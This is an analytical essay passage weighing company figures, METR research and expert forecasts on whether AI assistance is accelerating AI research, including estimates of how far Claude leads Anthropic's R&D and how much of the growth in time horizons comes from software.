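Companies' own figures show that AI is doing much more of their research work, but provide less evidence that the research has become faster. In June 2026, Anthropic said that delegating more of AI development to AI systems was speeding up its work, but that AI could not yet design and develop its successor autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

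Anthropic ran a test closer to what the models require, comparing the research decisions of its AI systems with those of its researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence that AI can supply some of the judgement in research as well as write code. But choosing well between possible next steps is only one part of running a research programme.

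In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, while people still supervised it. As Tadepalli explains, the company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

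The two findings are compatible. If the work Claude led took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the true effect could be larger. But a developer can automate a quarter of its research without coming close to doubling its pace, particularly if the remaining tasks or the experiments limit that pace.

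Anthropic's figures also allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability returns. The share of work that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, a logarithmic rate of 0.58 a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of 2.5 before he removes the effect of growing training compute. Using Anthropic's rate instead would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8. Six months is a short period, though, and Claude may be able to perform tasks that Anthropic does not yet let it lead.

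The writer and investor Ramez Naam doubts that an acceleration has begun. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But Cunningham and Whitfill, who both work at METR, say in a note on their joint paper that the evidence for any one of the possible bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

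Forecasters surveyed by METR in 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%. Those forecasts allowed for new chips.

All the laboratory evidence comes from companies whose compute was growing, so a faster pace could reflect larger training runs and more experiments as well as help from AI. METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023, compared with 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. This speedup alone cannot show that software had begun to improve itself faster, because training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year.

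In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat growth in the time horizon as proportional to the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Tadepalli reports that they estimate efficiency grew about 3.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, this implies that software accounted for 46% of the horizon's growth, or between 31% and 71% across the interval.

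If training compute had stopped growing and efficiency had continued at the same rate, the horizon would have doubled about every 285 days instead of every 131. Given the range of estimates for software's share, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 185 to 420 days. To restore the original pace, help from AI would have to make software progress about 2.2 times as fast. The speedup might need to be larger, because the rate of efficiency progress was estimated from years when researchers' compute for experiments was also growing.
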